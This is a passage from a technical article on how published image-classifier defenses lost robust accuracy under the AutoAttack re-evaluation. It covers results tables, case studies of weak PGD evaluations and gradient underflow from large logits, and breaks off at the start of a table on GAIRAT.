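In other cases the reported figure belongs to a different trained network, as Croce and Hein mentioned in the March version of their paper but not in the corresponding passage of the final one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model is a likely example. The study lists its reported accuracy as 47.04%, about one percentage point above the 46% in the 2017 paper. The higher figure probably refers to the network that Mądry and colleagues later released for download.

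The same problem applies to the three retrained models. Two of them, by Taghanaki and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, are among the 13 with large drops. One of these two had the largest drop in the study, so that drop was measured on a copy rather than on the network that produced the published figure. A faulty copy could exaggerate a drop, although Croce and Hein used the original code and thanked both first authors for their help.

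A reported accuracy can also be out of date. Other researchers had spent years attacking a few well-known models, and public web pages recorded the lowest accuracy anyone had reached. The table compares those records, as of March 2020, with AutoAttack's final results. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019.

| Model | Reported | Public record, March 2020 | AutoAttack |
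|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.03% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.43% | 53.07% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62% | 88.25% | 88.50% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 95.60% | 93.33% | 92.81% |

Anyone who followed these pages therefore already knew about the drops of about 3 points on the two CIFAR-10 models. The new finding was that one automatic run could nearly match the records and beat one of them. Most defenses had no such page, so the figure in the paper was the only one available.

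### One exception and two groups

Qin and colleagues' model was the only one that AutoAttack failed to push below its reported accuracy. They had reported 52.81% on CIFAR-10, and Croce and Hein measured 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000. Qin and colleagues had used a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 iterations per image. The three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack take 1,900 iterations in total.

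The March version also had one exception, but it was a different model, by Alayrac and colleagues, which kept 56.92% accuracy under attack compared with a reported 56.30%. The switch to targeted attacks lowered that to 56.03%. The final paper is slightly inconsistent about the number of exceptions, since its introduction allows for two, while the published abstract and the results section allow for one, which matches the results table.

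The 49 drops are spread out as follows.

| Drop | Models |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Up to 1 point | 4 |
| 1 to 5 points | 23 |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| 10 to 20 points | 2 |
| 20 to 30 points | 3 |
| More than 30 points | 8 |

The median drop is 3.92 points, but the mean is about 10.6, because the 13 largest drops make up more than three quarters of all the points lost. Only three models dropped by between 7 and 23 points. The published figures therefore fall into two fairly distinct groups, a majority that were a few points too high and a minority that were badly wrong.

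The 10-point cutoff between the two groups is a convenience and can mislead when the reported accuracy was low. The robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model fell from 28.1% to 18.95%, a loss of less than 10 points but about a third of the reported figure. The CIFAR-10 model at the bottom of the next table lost 11.52 points, which was only about a fifth of its reported accuracy.

### The 13 largest drops

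The first column names the people who proposed each defense. All the models are for CIFAR-10 except the one by Taghanaki and colleagues, which is for MNIST. The budget is 8/255 for most models, 0.031 for Xiao and colleagues, 0.02 for the two 2019 models by Pang and colleagues, and 0.3 for the MNIST model.

| Model | Defense | Clean accuracy | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
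| Taghanaki and colleagues | Passes the network's features through a kernel function meant to dampen small changes | 98.86% | 64.25% | 0.00% | 64.25 |
| Wang and Zhang, model A | Bilateral adversarial training, which alters labels as well as images | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | 39.97 |
| Xiao and colleagues | k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% | 33.90 |
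| Pang and colleagues (2019), model A | Three networks trained to differ in how they score the wrong classes | 91.22% | 34.0% | 1.02% | 32.98 |
| Zhang and Xu | Adversarial interpolation, which pushes training images toward other images | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Forces each class's internal features into a separate region | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.04 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | Replaces cross-entropy in training with distances to fixed class centers | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% | 31.40 |
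| Pang and colleagues (2019), model B | The same three-network method as model A | 93.44% | 30.4% | 0.00% | 30.40 |
| Wang and Zhang, model B | A second version of bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.25 |
| Zhang and Wang | Feature scattering, which alters a batch of training images together to spread out their features | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
| Kim and Wang | Sensible adversarial learning, a gentler adversarial training meant to protect clean accuracy | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% | 23.01 |
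| Chan and colleagues | Trains the network so that its gradients look like natural images | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% | 15.24 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), with adversarial training | Class centers combined with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% | 11.52 |

These 13 models come from ten papers. Two are the rejected ICLR submissions, by Zhang and Xu and by Kim and Wang. The other eight had passed peer review at major conferences, so acceptance was a poor guide to whether a reported figure would hold up under re-evaluation.

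Some models with large drops remained more robust than models with small ones. Six of the 13 models ended at about 1% or less, roughly where an undefended network would be. Chan and colleagues' model was one of these, and its drop was the second smallest in the table because they had reported only 15.5% originally. Wang and Zhang's model A lost 40 points but still classified more than a quarter of the images correctly under attack. Pang and colleagues' 2020 model with adversarial training ended within a point of Mądry and colleagues' model, so its class centers apparently added no robustness beyond what adversarial training gives by itself.

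Of the seven models that kept a substantial share of their accuracy, six were trained in some way on deliberately altered images. But such training did not guarantee robustness. Pang and colleagues tested their 2019 ensemble with and without adversarial training, and neither version kept more than 1.02%, even at a budget of 0.02, less than two thirds of the usual 8/255.

Even the remaining accuracies may be too high. Between the March and final versions of the study, the change to targeted attacks lowered the accuracy of Zhang and Xu's model, Zhang and Wang's model, and Wang and Zhang's model A by another 2 points. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model by only a quarter of a point, and the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' model rose from 17.99% to 18.50%.

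Clean accuracy separates most of the large drops in robust accuracy from the small ones. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, all seven with a clean accuracy above 89.9% lost more than 15 points, while only two of the other 18 lost more than 10. This pattern was found after the fact, and the cutoff is narrow, because the most robust model had a clean accuracy of 89.69%. Still, adversarial training usually makes a network somewhat worse at classifying unaltered images, so the several defenses that seemed to combine high robustness with almost no such loss deserved more scrutiny than they got.

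### Randomized defenses

Randomness makes an attack harder to score, because an altered image may fool the model on one run and not on the next. Croce and Hein therefore classified every altered image five times and averaged the results. They also had APGD follow the average of 20 gradients computed at the same point at each step, the method that Athalye and colleagues had used against random resizing. Square Attack kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes, and they gave it 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000 because this is slow. They left FAB out of the standard procedure because it returns images on or very near the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can undo the error.

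The nine evaluations cover only three papers, all on CIFAR-10. Wang, Shi and Osher combined five networks that add random noise to their calculations. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. JEM, by Grathwohl and colleagues, trains one network both to classify images and to model what natural images look like. Before classifying an image, JEM can change it in a few partly random steps toward one that the network scores as more natural. The number in each model's name is the number of steps.

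| Model | Budget | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Shi and Osher | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% | 5.9 |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% | 26.5 |
| ME-Net alone | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% | 22.6 |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% | 37.7 |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.15% | 33.6 |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% | 13.4 |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% | 24.6 |
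| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.49% | 21.6 |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% | 8.2 |

Seven of the nine randomized models fell by more than 10 points, a far higher share than among the deterministic models. But six of the nine are the same defense at different settings, so counted by defense, the share is closer to two out of three.

The JEM rows are also the least certain. Grathwohl and colleagues had published their results at these budgets only as plots, so Croce and Hein estimated the reported figures from tables in a later version of the paper that covered other budgets. These estimates could be off by several points, which matters for JEM-0 at 4/255 but hardly for a drop of 37.7. Croce and Hein's own figures for JEM-1 and JEM-10 may also be too high, because they attacked only JEM-0 directly, using the ordinary attacks with five restarts, and then tried the same altered images on the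 other two models.

The evidence on ME-Net is firmer because its paper stated the figures outright and its authors supplied the models. The defense runs so slowly that Croce and Hein used only 1,000 test images and skipped Square Attack, but the drops of 22.6 and 26.5 points are much too large for the small sample to explain.

APGD with cross-entropy was the strongest single attack on all nine randomized defenses, whereas the targeted DLR loss usually did better on deterministic models. With cross-entropy, the attack keeps reducing the model's confidence in the correct class even after the label has changed. This moves the image further past the decision boundary, so the error is more likely to survive the next random draw. FAB produces images close to the boundary, where errors are less likely to survive. When Croce and Hein tried it on JEM-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 63.07%, compared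 with 11.69% under APGD with cross-entropy.

### How the ranking changed

The size of the overestimate varied between papers, so the re-evaluation changed the order of the models as well as their accuracy figures. The table lists the ten CIFAR-10 models with the highest reported accuracy at 8/255, along with Mądry and colleagues' model, and gives each one's rank among all 25.

| Model | Reported | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
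|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang, model A | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
| Wang and Zhang, model B | 58.6% | 5 | 29.35% | 21 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58% | 6 | 53.42% | 4 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57.4% | 7 | 54.92% | 3 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23% | 8 | 34.22% | 19 |
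| Alayrac and colleagues | 56.30% | 9 | 56.03% | 2 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), with adversarial training | 55.0% | 10 | 43.48% | 11 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

Sixteen models had reported a higher accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' model, but seven of them, including four of the top five, fell below its new score of 44.04%. One of the seven, by Ding and colleagues, ranked too low to appear in the table; it fell from 47.18% to 41.44%. An eighth, by Xiao and colleagues, was tested at the almost identical budget of 0.031. A researcher who chose the most promising defense from the published figures in early 2020 would probably have started with one weaker than plain adversarial training.

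Defenses had improved, but by less than reported. The best reported accuracy was 21.7 points above that of Mądry and colleagues, while the best accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.5 points above theirs. The top three models all used images from outside the CIFAR-10 training set. Carmon and colleagues and Alayrac and colleagues added unlabeled images, and Hendrycks and colleagues first trained their network on another dataset. The best model without extra images, by Rice and colleagues, was 9.4 points ahead of the Mądry model. All four used variations of adversarial training.

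Larger networks were not always more robust. Carmon and colleagues' 28-layer network was 3.5 points more robust than Alayrac and colleagues' 106-layer network.

The order changed on MNIST too. Atzmon and colleagues had reported the highest accuracy of the nine models, 97.35%, but their model came fifth under AutoAttack, with 90.85%. The model that came first had been trained so that its robustness could be proved mathematically. Among the five CIFAR-10 models for the l2 norm, where the drops were small, only the second and third models swapped places.

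## How many drops came simply from weak original attacks?

Four of the 13 largest drops came mainly from original attacks that stopped too early. The evidence is in the component scores, which are a defense's robust accuracy against each of AutoAttack's four attacks run alone.

APGD with cross-entropy is the most useful component for answering this question because it follows the gradient of the same loss as the PGD attack that most authors had already used. It differs only in the size and number of its steps. If it lowers accuracy far below the reported figure, the gradients were usable and the original attack did not follow them far enough. If accuracy stays near or above the reported figure and another attack succeeds, the problem lies in the loss or the gradients, which the next two sections cover.

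| Defense (CIFAR-10) | Reported | APGD with cross-entropy | Ordinary PGD, worst step size | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity with adversarial training | 34.0% | 5.02% | 17.23% | 1.02% |
| Ensemble diversity alone | 30.4% | 0.18% | 3.37% | 0.00% |
| Hidden-space separation | 32.32% | 8.16% | 17.04% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularization | 15.5% | 2.06% | 9.67% | 0.26% |

APGD with cross-entropy accounts for at least three quarters of the drop in every row. Its automatic step size might count as a trick, so the table also includes results for ordinary PGD without momentum from Croce and Hein's comparison of step sizes. Even with the least effective of the three step sizes, PGD left much less accuracy than the original papers had reported.

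Of the other nine large drops, APGD with cross-entropy accounts for about half of the drop for Taghanaki and colleagues' model and about a third of the drop for Xiao and colleagues' model. Under this attack, six of the remaining seven models stayed above their reported accuracy, and the other fell 0.6 points below it.

High accuracy under one of AutoAttack's component attacks is little evidence of robustness by itself. The Jacobian model kept 58.13% accuracy under FAB and 71.43% under Square Attack, so anyone who had run only those two would have judged the defense far more robust than its inventors did.

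### Ensemble diversity

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) combined three networks by averaging their output probabilities. An adversarial example made for one network often fools similar networks, so Pang and colleagues trained the three to agree on the right class but divide their leftover probability differently among the wrong ones. For a picture of a dog, one network might put its leftover probability on car, frog and ship, and another on plane, truck and cat.

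To measure the disagreement, they removed the correct class from each network's output and scaled the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

$$D = \det(M^\top M)$$

D is the squared volume that the vectors span. It equals 1 if no two networks put probability on the same wrong class, and 0 if any two spread theirs identically across the wrong classes. Training rewarded a high log D and also entropy, or spread, in the averaged output. Without the entropy reward, the best solution would give the right class all the probability, leaving none on the wrong classes to differ between networks.

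Diversity makes it harder to transfer an attack from one network to another, but a white-box attacker doesn't need to transfer anything. The attacker can follow the gradient of the averaged output to attack all three networks at once.

Pang and colleagues ran seven white-box attacks on the whole ensemble. The three that produced figures comparable with AutoAttack's were PGD, a version of it that starts from the original image (BIM), and a version with momentum (MIM). Each took ten steps of ε/10. The reported 30.4% came from PGD and the 34.0% from BIM, both at ε = 0.02.

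Ten steps of ε/10 can move a color value by ε at most. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and PGD starts our red value of 120 at 114. Even if every step goes upward, the value only reaches 122, short of its limit of 128. Any value that starts on the opposite side of the original from the limit it is moving toward will also fall short, and one that starts at the original reaches the limit only if the gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps.

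Tramèr and colleagues suspected that these attacks had not finished. They had noticed that BIM often beat PGD, although the two differ only in their starting point. The arithmetic above may explain BIM's advantage. They also doubted that the ensemble without adversarial training could keep 30.4% when an adversarially trained one kept only 27.8%. They expected that if PGD, BIM or MIM failed, the other two would too, because the three are so similar.

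They took the released ensemble without adversarial training and attacked it at a smaller budget of 0.01, strengthening the attack one change at a time.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Second attack added | 5% |
| Second attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

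The first three changes removed 38 of the 48 points and required only different settings in the same program. Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, which suggests that PGD had converged.

The second attack, named B&B after Brendel and Bethge, works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers toward the original. Pang and colleagues could have reduced accuracy to 7% without B&B, but not to zero with it, because it was not available when they published.

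The adversarially trained version of the method had a slightly higher reported accuracy, 34.0% under the original white-box attack, but that figure was also too high. Even Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 29.52%.

### Hidden-space separation

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, attributed adversarial examples to different classes lying too close together in the network's feature space. A network turns an image into a series of feature vectors before it computes the class scores. If the vectors for cats and dogs lie close together, a small change to an image can move its vector from one group to the other. Mustafa and colleagues gave each class a center in the feature space at several depths of the network, and trained the network to pull images toward their own class's center and away from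 the others.

They argued that an attacker can't succeed if the distance between classes is more than twice λ, the farthest an allowed perturbation can move an image's features. That is true, but their loss increases the separation without measuring λ. A network can have class centers that are far apart and still let a tiny change in an image move its features from one class to another. Adding attacked images to the training set helps with this only if the attack used to make them is strong.

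Mustafa and colleagues attacked the defense with the same ten steps of ε/10 that Pang and colleagues had used. This made their results easier to compare with Pang and colleagues' scores, which they included in their tables, but the attack had the same weakness. With adversarial training, they reported 46.7% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03. Croce and Hein list the reported accuracy as 32.32%, which probably belongs to a network released later, since its clean accuracy of 89.16% also doesn't match the paper's main CIFAR-10 networks.

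The defense passed all three of the paper's checks for gradient masking. Attacks with many steps beat attacks with one, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to zero. None of these checks could reveal that ten steps were too few. The paper also reports an adaptive attack that targeted the new training loss along with cross-entropy. It lowered accuracy only from 46.7% to 44.75%, but the paper mentions no increase in the number of steps.

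This is the least clear-cut of the four cases. Ordinary PGD worked far better on this model with a step of 2ε than with small steps, which suggests that the gradients were somewhat misleading as well. APGD with cross-entropy left 8.16% accuracy, and the targeted DLR loss reduced that to 1.13%. A longer attack therefore explains most, but not all, of the drop.

### Jacobian regularization

Researchers had noticed that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look faintly like the image itself, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, asked whether this also works in reverse, so that training a network to have image-like gradients would make it robust. (The Jacobian in the title is this gradient, with one number for each color value.)

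They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell real images from the classifier's gradients, which a small adaptor first converts to the same range of values as the images. The classifier learns both to label images correctly and to produce gradients that fool the discriminator. This was faster than adversarial training with seven-step PGD, taking 217 seconds per pass through the training data instead of 704.

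The theoretical support was thin. It relied on an earlier result about a classifier's linearized robustness ρ, roughly the distance to the nearest wrong class if the boundary were flat:

$$\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Here g is the gradient of the gap between the top two logits, α measures how closely g aligns with the image, and C is a constant. The inequality sets an upper bound on the robustness ρ. Raising α raises this bound but does not necessarily raise ρ.

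Chan and colleagues published their results at several attack lengths, which makes the weakness easy to see.

| CIFAR-10 model, budget 8/255 | 5 PGD steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in training | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| Jacobian regularization | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Jacobian regularization with one-step adversarial training | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

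Going from 10 to 20 steps lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by 1.4 points and the Jacobian network's by 12.1. The attack on the Jacobian network was plainly still making progress when it stopped at 15.5%, and ordinary PGD with 100 steps lowered the accuracy to 1.89%. Croce and Hein had to retrain this model, but its clean accuracy of 93.79% is close to the published 93.9%, so a faulty copy is unlikely to explain the drop.

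The third row is relevant to the paper's secondary claim that combining its method with one-step adversarial training beats seven-step adversarial training. At 20 steps, the combined network led by only 0.8 points, and it had just lost 5.1 points while the seven-step network lost 1.4. A longer attack might well have reversed the order, but this is a guess because the re-evaluation did not include the combined version.

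### Why adversarially trained models lost only a little

A single run of APGD with cross-entropy also brought accuracy below the reported figure on many models with small drops. Across all 49 deterministic models, it did so on 30 according to the results tables, although Croce and Hein's text gives the number as 21. On ordinary adversarially trained models, the result was usually only a point or two below the reported figure, because those models had been trained to resist this kind of attack.

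The table breaks down the drops for six such models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Model | Reported | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with targeted DLR | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Rice and colleagues | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.42% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57.4% | 57.23% | 54.94% | 54.92% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
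| Shafahi and colleagues | 46.19% | 43.66% | 41.64% | 41.47% |
| Wong and colleagues | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.21% |

The cross-entropy attack lowered the robust accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' model by 0.76 points, and the targeted attack lowered it by another 2.20. The second drop comes partly from the DLR loss and partly from the targets. With five restarts for each loss, untargeted APGD left accuracy at 61.47% with cross-entropy and 60.64% with DLR, and targeting nine classes in turn lowered it to 59.54%.

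Targeted attacks help because an untargeted attack tends to push an image toward whichever wrong class looks closest at the start. It may push a cat picture toward "dog" and get stuck just short of the boundary, even though pushing it toward "truck" would have worked. A targeted attack tries both "dog" and "truck".

Most of the drop for Mądry and colleagues' model came from the cross-entropy attack, while almost all of the drop for Wong and colleagues' model came from the targeted one. None of these six models dropped more than 5 points in total, so the original evaluations had been only slightly too easy.

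### The evaluation that AutoAttack could not beat

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained a network so that its loss changes almost linearly near each training image. The 180 restarts were only part of what made their evaluation so strong.

They had also used a multi-targeted attack, which tries to push each image toward every wrong class and succeeds if any attempt works, much like APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

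| CIFAR-10 model | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearization | 54.95% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training, same network size | 52.34% | 46.89% | not tested |
| TRADES | 53.41% | 52.58% | 53.08% |

If Qin and colleagues had published their untargeted result of 54.95%, the drop under AutoAttack would have been 2.11 points, about the same as for many other adversarially trained models. Their model was the study's one exception because of how they tested it.

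Their method's lead over plain adversarial training also depended on the attack. It was 2.6 points under the untargeted attack and 5.9 points under the stronger multi-targeted attack, although the stronger attack lowered the method's own score.

Their figure for TRADES was half a point below AutoAttack's, though at a slightly larger budget (8/255 instead of 0.031). It was also almost 4 points below the 56.43% that the TRADES paper reported. They published it about eight months before AutoAttack appeared.

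## How can large logits make a model look robust?

A classifier's logits can be so far apart that the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, and every image it fails to change counts as robust. In the 2020 study, the clearest signs of this are in the models from Atzmon et al., Pang et al. (2020), and Taghanaki et al.

### Why the gradient disappears

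In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating it with respect to the image x gives

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

The two forms are equal because the probabilities add up to 1. In the second, each wrong class i contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the correct class's logit, weighted by the current probability of class i. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, these weights approach zero, and so does the gradient.

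PGD in the maximum norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so with exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But neural networks usually run in single precision, a number format whose smallest positive value is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Anything much smaller underflows, meaning the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel value unchanged.

Suppose a three-class network gives an image logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. A second network is identical except that it multiplies every logit by 100.

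| | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | first | first |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.867 | 1 after rounding |
| Weight on the second class | 0.117 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, rounds to 0 |
| Weight on the third class | 0.016 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, rounds to 0 |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying a network's logits by 100 doesn't change the label it gives any image, so exactly the same altered images fool the original and scaled networks. But cross-entropy PGD can attack only the original. Anyone could therefore make an undefended network look robust to PGD by multiplying its logits by a large enough number. The DLR loss is the same for both networks because the factor of 100 cancels out.

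A gap of about 104 between the two highest logits makes all the weights underflow in single precision. In half precision, a coarser format that Wong and colleagues had recently proposed for training robust models, a gap of about 17 is enough.

Doubling the number of steps, a standard sanity check, doesn't detect this failure. If the gradient is zero, the extra steps change nothing, and the attack looks as if it has converged.

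### Dividing the logits

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on the CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, whose training method controls where the decision boundary lies. They ran 100 iterations of cross-entropy PGD on 1,000 test images at a budget of 0.031, attacking the original model and versions with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had very little effect. Dividing the logits made the same attack far more effective, although it changes none of the model's predicted labels.

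The results on the full test set show the same failure. The model classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. With cross-entropy loss, all six versions of PGD from the step-size comparison reduced accuracy only to 78.94%, as did APGD. The largest step was 20 times the smallest, but a larger step has no effect where the gradient is zero. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced accuracy to 47.99%.

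However, Atzmon and colleagues reported 43.17% robust accuracy, only 2.95 points above the 40.22% that AutoAttack measured. An attack with vanished gradients would have given them a figure near 79%, so their own evaluation must have avoided the problem somehow. The experiment therefore shows how an attack can fail, but it is not a case where that failure led to a false published claim.

Their MNIST model behaved similarly under cross-entropy, keeping 99.10% accuracy under APGD compared with 99.35% on unaltered images.

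### Distances as logits

The 2020 method by Pang and colleagues gives each class i a fixed center μᵢ and trains a network g to place the features of each image near the center of its own class. The training loss, which they call the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, is half the squared distance to the correct center:

$$L_{\mathrm{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2$$

The classifier picks the class with the nearest center. Its logits are the negative squared distances to the centers, z_i = −‖g(x) − μᵢ‖². Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. This is the same gap as in the example above, where the weights were 10⁻⁸⁷ or less.

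The table shows the two Max-Mahalanobis models for CIFAR-10 and the MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with targeted DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% |
| Max-Mahalanobis with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 49.73% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 98.86% | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

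Square Attack beat the cross-entropy attack on all three models and on both of Atzmon and colleagues' models. The 2019 guidelines describe this result as a warning sign, so a single run of a gradient-free attack would have exposed the problem.

The loss clearly affects the attack in every row, but it only partly explains the published figures. The explanation fits best for the adversarially trained Max-Mahalanobis model, where an evaluation based on cross-entropy would have produced roughly the figure that Pang and colleagues published. APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts left 55.91% robust accuracy, within a point of the reported 55.0%, and changing the loss removed another 12 points.

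The underflow explanation fits less well for the version without adversarial training. Its reported accuracy was 31.4%, far below the 89.48% measured with AutoAttack's cross-entropy component, so Pang and colleagues' own attack had worked much better. Underflow can explain why AutoAttack's component failed, but the original evaluation must have either missed the remaining adversarial examples for another reason or had a much milder form of the same problem.

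Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy reduced the accuracy of Taghanaki and colleagues' model to about 20%. A better run of the usual attack therefore explains about two thirds of the 64-point drop, and changing the loss explains the rest. The evidence that the model's logits are too large is also indirect. With cross-entropy, accuracy stayed between 20.2% and 20.7% whatever the step size, much as on Atzmon and colleagues' model, while losses that work directly on the logits reduced it to zero.

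### Is the scale or the softmax to blame?

Rescaling the logits changes the older Carlini-Wagner loss, which does not normalize the gap between the logits, but not the DLR loss. The Carlini-Wagner loss did not fail on the same models, which suggests that scale invariance is not essential.

The table shows the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured under the same attack with three different losses. The attack is PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, run for 100 iterations with five restarts.

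| Model | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
| Max-Mahalanobis | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% |
| Max-Mahalanobis with adversarial training | 56.01% | 44.36% | 44.87% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 20.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The Carlini-Wagner loss did at least as well as DLR on all four models and almost 10 points better on the first. Its gradient is ∇z_i − ∇z_y for the leading wrong class i, with no probability factor that could shrink to zero. Larger logits make this gradient longer, but PGD uses only its sign. APGD's rules for halving the step size don't depend on the scale either, because they depend only on whether the loss has increased. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough rescaling could still cause trouble in principle, but it would have to push the numbers outside the single-precision range.

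For these models, avoiding the softmax seems to have been enough, and DLR's extra division did not help. DLR's advantage over the Carlini-Wagner loss comes from other models, whose gradients are misleading in different ways.

Tramèr and colleagues diagnosed the Max-Mahalanobis method differently. They suspected that cross-entropy was the wrong loss for attacking it, as they do whenever a defense changes the training loss. They also considered the method's large logits, which reminded them of defensive distillation, a defense that Carlini and Wagner had helped break by dividing the logits by a constant. Doing the same here lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then targeted each wrong class in turn, changing the image to reduce the squared distance between its features and that class's center. This lowered accuracy to less than 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

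The small effect of dividing is good evidence that underflow was not the only obstacle. It is also hard to reconcile with the previous table. Tramèr and colleagues started from 24% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack, while Croce and Hein's cross-entropy attacks left more than 85%. The two groups may have attacked different trained networks or computed the loss differently. Tramèr and colleagues' initial attack already worked on most images, so there was less underflow for the division to fix.

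Dividing the logits also has a drawback, because it can spread the attack across several wrong classes. Suppose the correct logit is 0 and all nine wrong ones are −200. Dividing by 200 turns the wrong ones into −1, which is small enough to avoid underflow but gives all nine classes the same weight. The attack then pushes the image toward nine centers at once. The Carlini-Wagner loss and the attack on one center at a time each target a single wrong class, which may be why they did so much better.

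The explanation based on mismatched losses also has a problem, because the Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses don't use class centers, yet they reduced accuracy almost as far as the attack designed for this defense. An attacker evidently didn't need to copy the training loss. The squared distance to a wrong class's center is that class's logit with the sign reversed, so the custom attack also worked on the logits directly and bypassed the softmax. Tramèr and colleagues partly agree, since one lesson they drew is that cross-entropy is hard to optimize when the logits differ greatly.

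### When the logits are too close together

A later defense had nearly the reverse problem. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that concentrates on images near the decision boundary. The reasoning was that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, so training should spend that capacity where it matters most. GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps, out of a maximum of K, at which the network still labels it correctly. One version of the weight is

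$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the network misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1. One that survives five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that survives all ten has a weight of about 0.00005, so it has almost no effect on training.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the model on CIFAR-10 and attacked it using PGD with the logits multiplied by 10. They used the altered logits only to find the adversarial examples. The table compares their results with the published ones at a budget of 0.031. Friendly adversarial training is a variant that trains on attacked images that only just cause an error.

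| Model | Published, 20-step PGD | Same attack, logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
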